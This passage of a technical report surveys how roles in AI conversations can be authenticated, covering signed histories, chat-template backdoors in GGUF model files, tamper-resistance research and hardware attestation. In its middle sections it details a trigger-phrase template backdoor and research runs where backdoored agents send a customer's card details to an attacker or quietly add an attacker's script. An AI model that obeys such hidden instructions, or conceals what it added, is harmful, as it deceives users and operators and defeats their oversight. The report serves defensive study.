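If a user later edits a saved answer to make it look as if the model had given dangerous advice, the edited answer no longer matches the hash that the user signed. If the company rewrites the answer in its own favor, it can't produce the user's signature on the new hash. The company could also show one history to the user's phone and another to the laptop, but the devices compare their signed hashes and can present two conflicting ones as proof.

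When a conversation is deleted, the system replaces its hash with a new one computed from the old hash and the time of deletion, so the record still shows that a conversation existed. To share an excerpt, the user and server sign a separate chain for just that part. The recipient can then detect missing or rearranged messages without trusting the company's sharing link.

In a Python prototype, the cryptographic operations took from less than a millisecond to a few milliseconds. For 21 kilobytes of text, the extra data increased storage by 0.9%. The added time and storage are therefore unlikely to prevent adoption, but the difficulty of managing and protecting keys might. The design by Xing and colleagues does not cover how to store or replace keys or deal with their theft, and someone who stole a user's key could sign messages as that user.

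The two signatures show that both sides accepted the record. They don't prove that a particular model wrote the answer, and a user and a company working together could sign an invented conversation. The format also only partly fits role authentication, because a pair has places for the question, the answer and any files, but none specifically for a system message or a tool result. In the refund conversation, the customer's question and the agent's reply would fit, but the shop's instruction to ask first and the courier's note would need their own fields. The server would also have to check the record before each run of the model, since verifying a signature in court afterwards would be too late to stop a refund.

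## Self-hosting with a downloaded chat template

Suppose the shop with the refund agent switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one on its own server. The shop is an honest operator and wants every role label to be correct. But without a provider, it now has to apply the template, tokenize the messages and guard the keys itself.

### What the operator has to get right

| What the shop now controls | What it has to do |
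|---|---|
| Tokenizer settings | Encode message text so that it can't produce any reserved token, including tool markers |
| Chat template | Know which template the software applies and where it came from |
| Conversation history | Store it on the server, or verify tags on whatever the customer's browser sends back |
| Keys | Use a separate key for each role and keep all of them out of the model's input |

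Common software doesn't do all of this by default, as Zhan and colleagues found with vLLM and with the tokenizer option that misses many tool markers. Minja, a small template engine used in several programs for running models locally, leaves the problem to the developers who use it. Its developer, ochafik, warns in *minja.hpp* that a user can write a message that looks like a system prompt or a tool result, and advises cleaning up messages before the template runs.

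A newer template engine in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, has a feature called input marking. Instead of a single string, it returns a list of pieces, each with a flag showing whether it came from a message or from the template. The server can then look for reserved tokens only in the template's pieces, so it treats markers typed by a user as ordinary text. The documentation gives the example of a user who types an end marker and then a fake system message granting them administrator rights. Input marking protects against this only if somebody turns it on and the server uses the flags.

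Some templates also need changes to work with input flagging. If a template builds its markers by putting brackets around the role name from the request, the name is flagged as input, so the pieces don't form a reserved token and the model gets no real boundary. When a template joins several strings, the result is flagged as input only if every part was. A template that joins a customer's text with its own words could therefore remove the flag from the customer's text. The safest course is to type a marker into a test message and check the token ids that reach the model.

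With the right settings, these protections work as well on the shop's server as on a provider's. Someone who writes a web page can't access the shop's tokenizer, database or keys. The shop could also run a role-confusion detector like the one from Edelman and colleagues, if it had probes for its model.

### A program packed with the parameters

The shop will probably download a quantized version of the model, which stores each parameter in fewer bits and so needs less memory. Developers usually release the parameters at full precision, and volunteers then publish quantized versions. Most of these use GGUF, a format that packs everything needed to run a model into one file. A GGUF file has a header, metadata and the parameters. The metadata includes the chat template, a piece of text that the inference engine (the program that runs the model) loads automatically.

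Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized models there. The files contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

Most templates are programs, although they look like configuration. They are written in Jinja, a language with loops, conditions and ways to search and change text, and the engine runs them on every request. Developers use Jinja's features to insert tool descriptions, switch reasoning on and off, and drop old reasoning from the history. A distributor can use the same features to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition.

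Let *T* be the original template, *m* the list of messages, *τ* a trigger phrase and *π* the attacker's instruction. The altered template *T*′ produces

*T*′(*m*) = *π* followed by *T*(*m*), if the latest user message contains *τ*

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

The instruction goes into the system context, before the operator's system message. Without the trigger, the modified template produces the same output as the original, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the change. The attacker doesn't need to send the trigger, because they can choose a phrase that users are likely to type. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds.

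Filters that check messages for injected instructions also miss *π*, because they run on what the user or a tool sent, before the template adds its text.

### What happened when the trigger appeared

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions: the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers.

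Average accuracy was about 90% with the original template and no trigger phrase. It fell to 15% when the altered template was used and the input contained the trigger phrase. The phrase alone, or the altered template alone, changed accuracy by less than 2 points on average, although the change reached 6 points for gpt-oss-20b. The false answers were fluent. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had wanted for his son, a model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

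Larger models were generally easier to misuse in this way. Accuracy under attack was 19.2% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.2% for one with 70 billion. Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed highest, at 67.6%. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation that the attack relies on a model's ability to follow instructions, although they don't claim to have proved it.

A second hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. The models did so about 90% of the time when instructed to make the address visible, 81% when instructed to hide it in a comment, and 67% when instructed to encode it. The attack worked about equally well in all four inference engines tested: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang.

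The engine can still make a difference if it doesn't use the bundled template. A participant in the Hugging Face forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* suggests that Ollama's templates sometimes differ from those inside GGUF files. Such a mismatch might accidentally disable a backdoor, but it also means that an operator who inspects the file may read a template that never runs.

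### Agents with an altered template

The researchers also ran 3,868 agent episodes on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. In AgentDojo, the attacker achieved their goal in 60.9% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with gpt-oss-20b and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%.

Fogel and colleagues call Qwen3-8B's low attack success rate a side effect of its long reasoning, not a safety property. In most of the failed attacks, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens. A model that keeps to the user's task has still resisted the attack, even if by accident. In every successful attack, the model openly mentioned the hidden instruction in its reasoning, where an operator might have noticed it.

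Defences made for ordinary prompt injection did little. The table gives the attack's success rate on Agent Security Bench with Mistral-8B.

| Defence | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0 |
| Repeating the user's task after outside text | 82.0 |
| Marking outside text with delimiters | 78.7 |
| Instructions to ignore injected commands | 36.2 |

The last defence more than halved the attack's success rate, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks, even without an attack. All of these defences guard against outside text, whereas the template's instruction arrives as system text. Better training in the instruction hierarchy is unlikely to help either, because a model that follows the hierarchy gives system text more weight.

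Two demonstrations used popular agent programs without modifying them. In one, a shopping agent using the altered template reached a mock checkout page four times, and each time it sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase. In three runs that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing. In the other, a user asked a coding agent to prepare a web application for release, and the agent added a link to the attacker's script without mentioning it in its explanation of the changes.

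*BadTemplate* (2026) also covers three closed models. Outsiders can't alter these models' tokenizer files, so the experiments put the hidden instructions in the system prompt instead. This is a reasonable stand-in because the altered template also works by giving the model system instructions that the operator never wrote.

### What an altered template does to each protection

Suppose the shop's downloaded template adds a system instruction to issue refunds without asking whenever a message mentions a courier.

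Reserved tokens still stop the customer from typing a turn boundary. But the template writes the real boundaries, so the model treats the system turn it adds the same way as the shop's own. Input marking doesn't prevent this, because it correctly records the added words as coming from the template.

Whether **role embeddings** help depends on what assigns the role numbers. If the software takes them from the template's output, every token of the hidden instruction gets the system number. If the server takes them from its message list, the hidden instruction isn't in that list, and the server can refuse the request or give those tokens the lowest role. The server would need an exception for text that a legitimate template adds, such as markers and tool descriptions.

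Signatures don't help if the program checks them before the template runs. All five tags in the refund conversation match, so the program passes the messages to the template. The template can then add its instruction, or change the customer's "No" to "Yes", and no tag covers the result.

**Server-side history** stays correct in the database, but the template renders the whole conversation again for each request, so it could alter turn 3 in the input for turn 6. Because the hidden instruction never enters the database, anyone reviewing the conversation later would find a refund that the customer had declined and no instruction that explained it.

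Checks on the agent's actions are more reliable because they run after the model produces its tool call. A payment program that requires the customer's signed consent would still refuse this refund. Fogel and colleagues didn't test such a defence, and it wouldn't stop a model from giving false answers.

### Why the hub's scans missed the files

The researchers uploaded several altered GGUF files to Hugging Face to see whether anyone would notice, and later removed them. Hugging Face's scans include checks for malware, unsafe loading of saved data and vulnerabilities in model files. A screenshot shows that the scan of one file, an altered Phi-4 model, finished with no warnings.

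The scanners checked for malicious code, and a sentence addressed to the model runs no code on the host. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, the JFrog scanner examines code in model files for malicious uses. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101*, a scanner rule written for GGUF templates, covers templates that could run harmful code on the host if the engine doesn't isolate them. As of July 2026, the security features listed in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* included scans for malware and leaked passwords, but no check of the text a template passes to the model.

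The hub's display can also mislead a careful user. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, an earlier account from Fogel and Cohen's employer, Pillar Security, warns that a repository can show a clean template online while the downloaded file contains an altered one. A mismatch can also occur without tampering. According to *Chat Template Editor*, a tool on Hugging Face's site, when a repository has several GGUF files, Hugging Face's interface returns the template from an arbitrary one of them.

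Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system, though it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

### How common altered templates are

Known cases of malicious templates are rare. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, surveyed about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face for the software company Splunk in January 2026 and found none. The scanner read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which contain the metadata, because downloading every file in full would have taken far too long. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. Fogel and colleagues counted many more distinct templates three months later, so the survey's method may have merged or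 missed some.

*Canary*, a 2026 audit of 185,000 models, reports 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000. Twenty tried to run code on the host. The other four changed the model's behaviour under certain conditions. The clearest example of these inserted a link into the conversation and told the model not to mention its hidden instructions. Its repository has "test" in the name, so it may have been an experiment rather than an attack on the public. The audit claims to have no false positives, but describes its findings as prompts for review, not proof of malice.

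An operator seems unlikely to download such a template by chance, given only four cases in 130,000. That rate is less reassuring for a company that an attacker might target, because the attacker needs only one file that the company will install.

### Comparing the template with the original

A person can read a change to a template, unlike a change to the parameters. Fogel and colleagues released a program that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and shows any lines that differ. Before loading a new model, an operator could use it to compare the downloaded file with one from the original developer. The program must read the downloaded file itself, because the hub may display a different template from the one in the file.

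Differences are common, however, and most are harmless. Hodgkinson found that mismatches usually reflected style or a different inference engine. Some distributors advertise much larger changes. *Qwen Sharp Chat Templates* adds a system prompt to every conversation to make answers shorter and more useful. It builds on *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, which searches the user's messages for tags, such as one requesting deeper reasoning, and can add matching instructions to the system message. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* also checks tool results for signs of errors and inserts a warning when a tool keeps failing.

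The shop could review one template, record its hash and refuse to start the model if the hash changed. When it edited the template itself, it would record a new hash. Fogel and colleagues conclude that comparing templates would raise too many false alarms to be practical, which is true for a hub checking thousands of custom templates but less so for the shop.

A simpler option is to ignore the bundled template and use the developer's official version, which llama.cpp can load from a separate file at startup. If the shop chose someone else's improved version, it would have to trust that distributor too.

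Hubs could also scan for suspicious patterns. Fogel and colleagues suggest flagging templates that loop over the messages, test a user's text for a particular phrase and then add system text, especially if the added text claims authority or contains web addresses. They consider this combination unlikely in a benign template, but *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* does all three for legitimate reasons, so a scanner would have to assess the added wording. An attacker could also disguise the trigger or spread the logic over several parts of the template to avoid detection.

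In November 2026, Fogel and Hofman presented a free scanner that combines such rules with a classifier trained on templates from the hub, according to OWASP (2026), the software security foundation that hosted the talk. *Canary* also analyses a template's structure without running it. Running a template on a few sample conversations would be less useful, because a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

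### Signing the file and the template

A signature over the whole GGUF file would protect everything in it, including the parameters and the tokenizer settings. People currently redistribute these files without signatures or any record of who changed what. Hugging Face supports signed commits, which show who uploaded a change but not whether the template matches the developer's. A malicious distributor can sign an altered file with their own key.

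The original developer can't easily sign the quantized file, because somebody else makes it later and every parameter in it may differ from the original. The template, however, can pass through quantization unchanged. The developer could therefore sign it separately:

*s* = Sign(*k*, model name, version, *H*(*T*))

Here *k* is the developer's private key and *H*(*T*) is the template's hash. The engine would check *s* against the template in the downloaded file. The signature should also cover the model name and version. Otherwise, a distributor could attach a genuine but unsuitable template, such as an older one with a known fault.

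Fogel and Hofman have proposed something similar for CycloneDX, a standard for listing a product's components. Their proposal would make the chat template a component with its own hash and signature. To protect the shop, inference engines would also have to check the signature before loading the template. Anyone who customized a template would have to sign it, and the shop would have to decide whose signatures to trust.

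A valid template signature also wouldn't cover the model's parameters. A distributor who couldn't change the template undetected could instead train a backdoor into the model, which takes more work but leaves no readable instruction.

### Limiting what a template can do

Engine developers have already restricted templates to stop them from running arbitrary code on the host, which a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, allowed in 2024. Isolating the template from the rest of the machine fixes that flaw, but an isolated template can still write a sentence into the model's input.

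Minja supports only the parts of Jinja that major models use, but these include conditions, loops and string operations, which are enough for a backdoor. A much simpler format could list the fixed markers for each role and let the engine fill in the messages. A template in this format could still add a fixed instruction to every conversation, but it couldn't make the instruction depend on a trigger, so a single test would reveal it.

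Many current models need more than fixed markers. One compromise would let templates make decisions based on roles and settings but not on the words of a message. This would rule out phrase triggers while leaving tool descriptions and reasoning settings intact. It would break templates that search replies for old reasoning, so engines would have to search for it themselves.

Fogel and colleagues argue for controlling who writes templates rather than restricting the templates themselves, partly because templates can also improve safety. They tested templates that remove role markers from user text and wrap it in a block labelled untrusted. In a test that gave 100 malicious requests to one model from each family, these templates and a safety-oriented system prompt together raised the refusal rate by an average of 12.5%. The models refused none of the harmless questions.

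### Checking the rendered input

The shop could also check what the template produced before the model reads it. Let *y* be the final token sequence and *P* a program that splits *y* at the reserved markers and recovers the role and text of each message. The server then requires

*P*(*y*) = *m*

where *m* is the list of messages whose tags it has already verified. A hidden system turn would appear in *P*(*y*) as an extra message. An instruction added to the shop's own system message, or a changed "No", would also make the two lists differ. The server has to check every request, because the sequence is normal until the trigger appears.

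Legitimate templates would also fail this exact test because they insert tool descriptions, remove old reasoning and, in Qwen's case, put tool results inside user turns. The checking program would need a list of permitted changes for each model, and that list should not come from the template's distributor.

Input marking could make this easier, because the server could collect the pieces that llama.cpp attributes to the template and compare them with a list of approved strings. "Issue refunds without asking" wouldn't be on the list. The server would also have to confirm that the remaining pieces reproduced every message in order and under the correct role, since a template could drop or move a message without adding any words.

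A business that runs one model may find it easier to replace the template than to write such a checker. It could write a short program that builds the token sequence directly from the verified messages, as OpenAI's library does for gpt-oss, so the downloaded template would never run. The business would still have to trust the model's parameters, and its customers would have to trust the business, which could skip any of these checks.

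## When the attacker runs the model

Unlike the shop with the refund agent, a hostile host doesn't want its role labels to be correct. Someone who downloads gpt-oss to get around OpenAI's rules can write a system message, a role that OpenAI reserves for itself on its own service, because no OpenAI server is involved.

### What the host controls

The argument that no check on the input can stop such a person has three premises:

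1. The host chooses everything that enters the network, including the token ids, the position numbers and any role vectors.
2. Every check on that input is a separate program, which the host can remove.
3. The network's output depends only on its parameters and its input.

Suppose an honest server receives a genuine system message, verifies its signature and turns the message into an input *x*. The network, with parameters *θ*, computes *F*(*θ*, *x*). A hostile host can write the same words without a signature, skip verification and build the same *x*. The network then computes *F*(*θ*, *x*) again, with the same probabilities for every next token. Training can't make the model treat these two cases differently, because the model receives the same input in both.

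Better role perception doesn't help here, because a model that follows role labels perfectly also follows the host's false ones.

The host also controls the assistant's words. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models and found all of them vulnerable to harmful requests when the host wrote the start of the reply.

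### What the host still cannot forge

The host controls only its own copy of the model. It can insert "OpenAI has approved this request" as a system message, but it can't sign that message as OpenAI, because the private key isn't in the model file. It also can't make a thinking block that Anthropic's servers would accept. If a bank requires a customer's signature for a payment and checks the signature itself, the payment fails without a valid one, even if the host's model treats the payment as authorized.

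A transcript from a self-hosted model is therefore only as trustworthy as the host. The host may have edited a reply, invented it or written its opening words. The host can sign the transcript with its own key, but the signature shows only that the host vouches for the transcript.

The argument might fail in two ways. A developer could change the parameters so that the model works only when *x* contains a signature that the host can't make. Or special hardware could stop the host from changing the software unnoticed, which would undermine the second premise.

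### A signature check built from neurons

The first approach includes Russinovich and Salem's idea of putting the signature check inside a downloaded model, for which they give no design. Although a trained language model can't do the calculation reliably, a developer could build the check from artificial neurons with fixed parameters. Any digital circuit can consist entirely of NAND gates, which output 0 if both input bits are 1 and output 1 otherwise. A common type of neuron, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute this exactly:

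NAND(*a*, *b*) = 1 − max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

With enough of these gates, a network could check a signature without ever making a mistake.

To warn about dishonest training companies, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how to attach a signature check to any classifier. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans, and the company hides a check that reads part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the decision. Without the company's private key, someone who can only submit applications can't feasibly find one on which the altered and original models make different decisions.

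Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, used the same idea to keep unauthorized users out. They placed a signature check beside ResNet-18, an image classifier. The user supplies a secret key with each batch of images, and the system uses it to sign part of the first image. If the signature is valid, the system returns the classifier's answers. Otherwise, it scrambles them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, accuracy was 92.26% with the right key and 9.91% with a wrong one, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has many more categories, accuracy was 80.11% with the right key and 0.09% with a wrong one.

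### Where the keys would have to be

With a MAC, the secret key would be among the model's parameters, where the host could read it. A digital signature would avoid this because the model would contain only the public key.

But someone still has to sign the history, and this is difficult for a self-hosted model. The host's machine generates the replies, and if the signing key is also on that machine, the host can sign anything. If the developer signs every reply on its own server instead, the model can no longer work without that server, and customers who host a model for privacy have to send their conversations to the developer. The developer also couldn't verify that the model wrote a reply, since the host could submit any text for signing.

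The developer could sign only system messages written in advance. This would avoid the problem of replies, but an operator could then use only instructions the developer had approved, which would remove much of the reason to host a model.

### Removing the check

Even with the keys in the right places, the host can edit the network. Let *v* be 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it isn't. The design by Ngo and colleagues then amounts to

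output = *v* · *f*(*x*) + (1 − *v*) · *g*(*x*)

where *f* gives the real answers and *g* gives scrambled ones. The host can set *v* to 1 permanently, or run *f* by itself. It could also put its own public key in place of the developer's and sign its own messages. Ngo and colleagues claim protection only against people who send inputs and see outputs, and leave attackers who can read the parameters to future work.

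Fine-tuning (further training) wouldn't necessarily remove the check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive gradient descent, the usual training method. In Ngo and colleagues' design, the check is separate from the classifier, so it survives any change to the classifier. That separation also makes the check easy to delete, so a check that survives fine-tuning may not survive if the host edits the network directly.

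A developer might try to hide the check instead. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the full parameters and the training data. These constructions apply to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single random hidden layer. They let the key holder change the model's answers, while everyone else can still use the model normally. A role check has to withhold normal use from people without a signature, so these results don't show that a developer could hide such a check.

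### Training the model to refuse unsigned messages

A developer could train the model to refuse unsigned instructions, as current models are trained to refuse dangerous requests. This requirement would be spread throughout the parameters, so the host would find it harder to remove than a separate circuit. However, the model could only estimate whether a signature was valid.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's trained refusals survive tampering. They applied nine methods, mostly kinds of fine-tuning, to 21 open-weight models and tried 40 settings for each combination. They counted a tampered model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They scored how fully each one complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. For every model, the most harmful tampered version scored above 0.74.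 The 21 models included five variants of Llama-3-8B with published defences against tampering.

These tests covered only refusals of harmful requests, but there is little reason to expect refusals of unsigned messages to last longer. They might be easier to remove. An attacker typically needs harmful examples to undo a refusal to help with weapons, but could use ordinary chat data, which has no signatures, to teach a model to answer unsigned messages.

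*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make fine-tuning itself slow. Training changes the parameters in small steps. The largest step that keeps training stable is about 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the model's error curves as the parameters change, so a larger *L* means more steps. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the strongest effects of some layers by a large number and adds layers that cancel the change. This makes *L* much larger without changing the model's answers. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds.

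They also tested nine earlier defences on Llama-3.1-8B, most of which suppress hazardous biology knowledge. The defended models initially scored 20% to 34% on a test of this knowledge. At one common training speed, 23 to 70 steps raised their scores to between 61% and 64%.

SpecDef slows down ordinary training, but Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training with a linear increase in model size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down, so a successful defence would have to work in some other way.

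Even if a model resisted fine-tuning perfectly, its host could still write false roles into the input. The host could also deceive the model about whether a signature is valid, in the same way that it could deceive the model about a role.

### Locks that need a secret to work

A stronger lock would make the useful calculation itself depend on something the host doesn't have. Early versions put a password in the prompt. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few examples could recover the locked abilities without the password.

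In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, Khan (2025) scrambles the model's internal vectors just before its output layer and reverses the scrambling for users with the right key. Separate keys unlock general, coding and mathematical tasks. In small tests on two models, the right key unlocked 91% to 96% of prompts of its own type, and a wrong key unlocked at most 10%. But the scrambling is an extra step in the software that runs the model, so a hostile host can delete it. Khan excludes this attack by assuming that the step "cannot be bypassed in the serving stack".

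El Feghali and colleagues instead use the key to rearrange the model's parameters. The published file works as an ordinary model. The key lists pairs of attention heads and pairs of neurons in different layers, which together contain about 5% of the parameters. Swapping the members of each pair produces a second model with extra abilities. The developer has to train both arrangements from the start, because swapping parts of a finished model would ruin it.

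They trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The smaller one memorized 400 invented biographies. With the key it recalled all of them, and without the key it recalled none. The researchers then attacked it in two ways:

- They fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies. After 100 passes through this data, it still knew nothing about the other half.
- They applied random parts of the correct key. Recall stayed near zero until they used more than 90% of it.

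This is better evidence than exists for the password locks, but it has limits. An attacker couldn't work out the missing facts, because one biography contains no clues to another, but might be able to recover a missing ability. The larger model learned to follow instructions in its keyed arrangement from Alpaca, a public dataset, so a host could fine-tune the public arrangement on the same data. A simple statistical test could also partly identify which parameters the key moves, although not how it pairs them. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof and acknowledge that an attacker with more computing power might search for the key.

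*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that earlier locks on parameters also weaken when someone fine-tunes the model after release, because fine-tuning changes the values that the locks treat as fixed.

A lock of this kind controls who can use an ability, so even an unbreakable one wouldn't authenticate roles. The key unlocks the whole model rather than a particular message, so anyone who has it can run the unlocked model and write any role into the input. Checking individual messages would require someone other than the attacker to keep the key and run the model, as a hosted service already does.

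### Hardware that reports what it runs

The second approach restricts what the host can do with the machine and leaves the model unchanged. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the system. It can hide a calculation from the cloud company that owns the computer (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it ran. In remote attestation, someone elsewhere checks this statement before trusting the machine.

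Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how this works for language models. In outline, there are four steps:

1. The provider publishes its server software and a hash of the finished program.
2. The chip hashes the software that is actually running and signs the result.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the two hashes.
4. The client encrypts the prompt so that only the program inside the protected machine can read it.

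The attestation should cover more than the software. A simple version is

*a* = Sign(*k*, *H*(software), *p*, *n*)

where *k* is a private key inside the chip, *p* is the public key for the client's encrypted connection, and *n* is a random number that the client has just chosen. The random number stops the host from replaying an attestation that it obtained before changing the software. The public key is meant to stop it from presenting one machine's attestation while the client talks to another.

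For role authentication, the hash has to cover the tokenizer settings, chat template and model parameters as well as the server program. Otherwise, the host could install an altered template and still pass attestation. Attestation shows only which code is running, so someone also has to read that code and confirm it handles roles correctly.

What this achieves depends on who runs the model and who wants assurance:

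| Host | Who wants assurance | What attestation can provide |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company | The shop that rents its machine | Evidence that the shop's own tokenizer and template are running |
| The shop | Its customers | Evidence of which software reads their messages |
| An owner with encrypted parameters | The model's developer | Decryption only inside approved software |
| An owner with a plain copy of the parameters | The model's developer | Nothing |

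In the third case, the developer would publish only an encrypted model. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the necessary step of giving a machine a secret only after successful attestation. If the secret is the decryption key, the machine's owner can run the model but can't read its parameters or replace the software that assigns roles. This would restrict the host in a way that no input check can, but it would also remove much of what people want from open-weight models, such as the freedom to study and modify them.

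Someone with an unencrypted copy of a model can run it on an ordinary computer that makes no attestations. Nobody else needs to trust that computer, so nobody can reject it for lacking them. Millions of unencrypted copies of current open-weight models already exist, and encrypting the parameters of later releases wouldn't affect those copies.

### Current services and known attacks

Companies already sell model access of this kind, mainly for privacy. In September 2026, Cohere added it to Model Vault, a service that runs models separately for each customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider should be able to see customers' data. Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model so that auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak anything. Auditors could also use the published software to check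 how it builds role labels. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference too.

Several attacks have weakened the evidence that an attestation provides. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious when the host is hostile, because it requires physical access to the machine, which the host has. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that sits between a memory module and the computer and records the encrypted data passing through. It cost less than $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of about $170,000 for such equipment.

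Intel's server chips encrypt memory so that the same data always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers recorded the encrypted forms of a table of values that the chip uses when it signs. They then watched which entries the chip read and worked out its secret key, which let them sign any attestation. They passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running a language model without any protection, and they presented a different computer's attestation as their own.

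Schneier notes that the attack also requires control of the operating system, but a host already has that. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what their chips are meant to prevent, and Intel has said it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes an earlier attack, WireTap, which obtained a signing key from machines with older memory in under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop trusting arbitrary participants based on an attestation.

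Chuang and colleagues describe two responses. Clients can verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular chips known to be in safe locations. Both work well for the shop that rents a cloud machine, but they don't help a developer who wants to send an encrypted model to a machine in a stranger's home.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server the client meant to reach. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could silently redirect a client's connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised machine, and the client would then encrypt its data for that machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected the system that Meta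 uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. Including the connection's public key in the attestation, as in the formula above, may therefore not be enough.

### Signatures that models leave in their outputs

A hosted model's outputs contain another possible proof of origin. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) derives it from the last few steps of the model's calculation. The model scales its internal vector to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. It then stretches, rotates and shifts the vector to get a score for every possible next token. These operations turn the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and every set of scores lies on its surface.

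Suppose the vector has two numbers and length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8), and the last layer doubles the first number. The output is (1.2, 0.8). Anyone who knows the doubling rule can check an output (*u*, *v*):

(*u* / 2)² + *v*² = 1

The real output passes, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If someone changes it to (1.2, 0.9), the sum is 1.17 and the output fails.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, and each model has its own ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues took outputs from four open-weight models and measured how far each output lay from every model's ellipse. The closest ellipse always belonged to the model that had produced the output, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

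The ellipse can work like the secret key of a MAC. The provider gives it to a trusted third party, who can then check whether a disputed output came from the model. An outsider could try to calculate the ellipse from many outputs, but the researchers estimate that collecting enough of them would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. The calculation for the larger model would then take thousands of years with their method. The difficulty grows only polynomially with model size, so the protection is much weaker than that of a real MAC, and nobody has ruled out a faster method.

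Publishing the parameters reveals the ellipse, which depends only on the model's last layers. Any host can then calculate valid outputs for whatever text it wants to attribute to the model. It can also change those layers so that the model's genuine outputs no longer match the original ellipse.

The method has problems even for closed models. It needs the probabilities of many possible tokens at every step, and most providers return only text. A forger could also collect genuine outputs from different replies and join them to form a sentence the model never wrote, and each output would still pass. Finlayson and colleagues suggest comparing the sequence with a database of everything the provider has produced, or using another model to test whether each output fits the words before it.

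Signing the text of each reply is an easier way for a provider to prove what its assistant wrote. The signature covers the whole reply and doesn't require token probabilities. Publishing the model later wouldn't reveal the private key, because the key isn't one of the model's parameters. The ellipse is more useful for investigating an output that the provider didn't sign.

### Misuse by the model's owner

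Role authentication keeps a model from treating web page text as the user's message, or a shop customer's message as the operator's. Someone who runs a model at home for personal use is both the operator and the user, so a system message they write does come from the operator. If they ask it for help with a crime, every message may still have the correct role.

Preventing that kind of misuse means limiting what the model will do for anyone, including its legitimate operator. Those limits can conflict with obedience to system messages. A business needs that obedience from a self-hosted model, but it also helps an owner with harmful plans. A developer could reserve a higher role for its own safety rules, but the owner of a plain copy can leave those rules out or write new ones under the same label.

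Developers who worry about misuse by owners therefore have to act before release. They can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so the model has less to reveal to anyone. Hossain and colleagues mention safeguards based on ignorance as an alternative to refusals but didn't test them. Developers can also release a model in stages, attach conditions to its licence, or keep the most capable versions on their own servers. A licence gives a developer grounds to sue an owner who breaks it, but it doesn't technically prevent misuse. Keeping the parameters private stops others from running the model themselves, at least until someone steals the parameters, but it also denies the honest shop the benefits of self-hosting.
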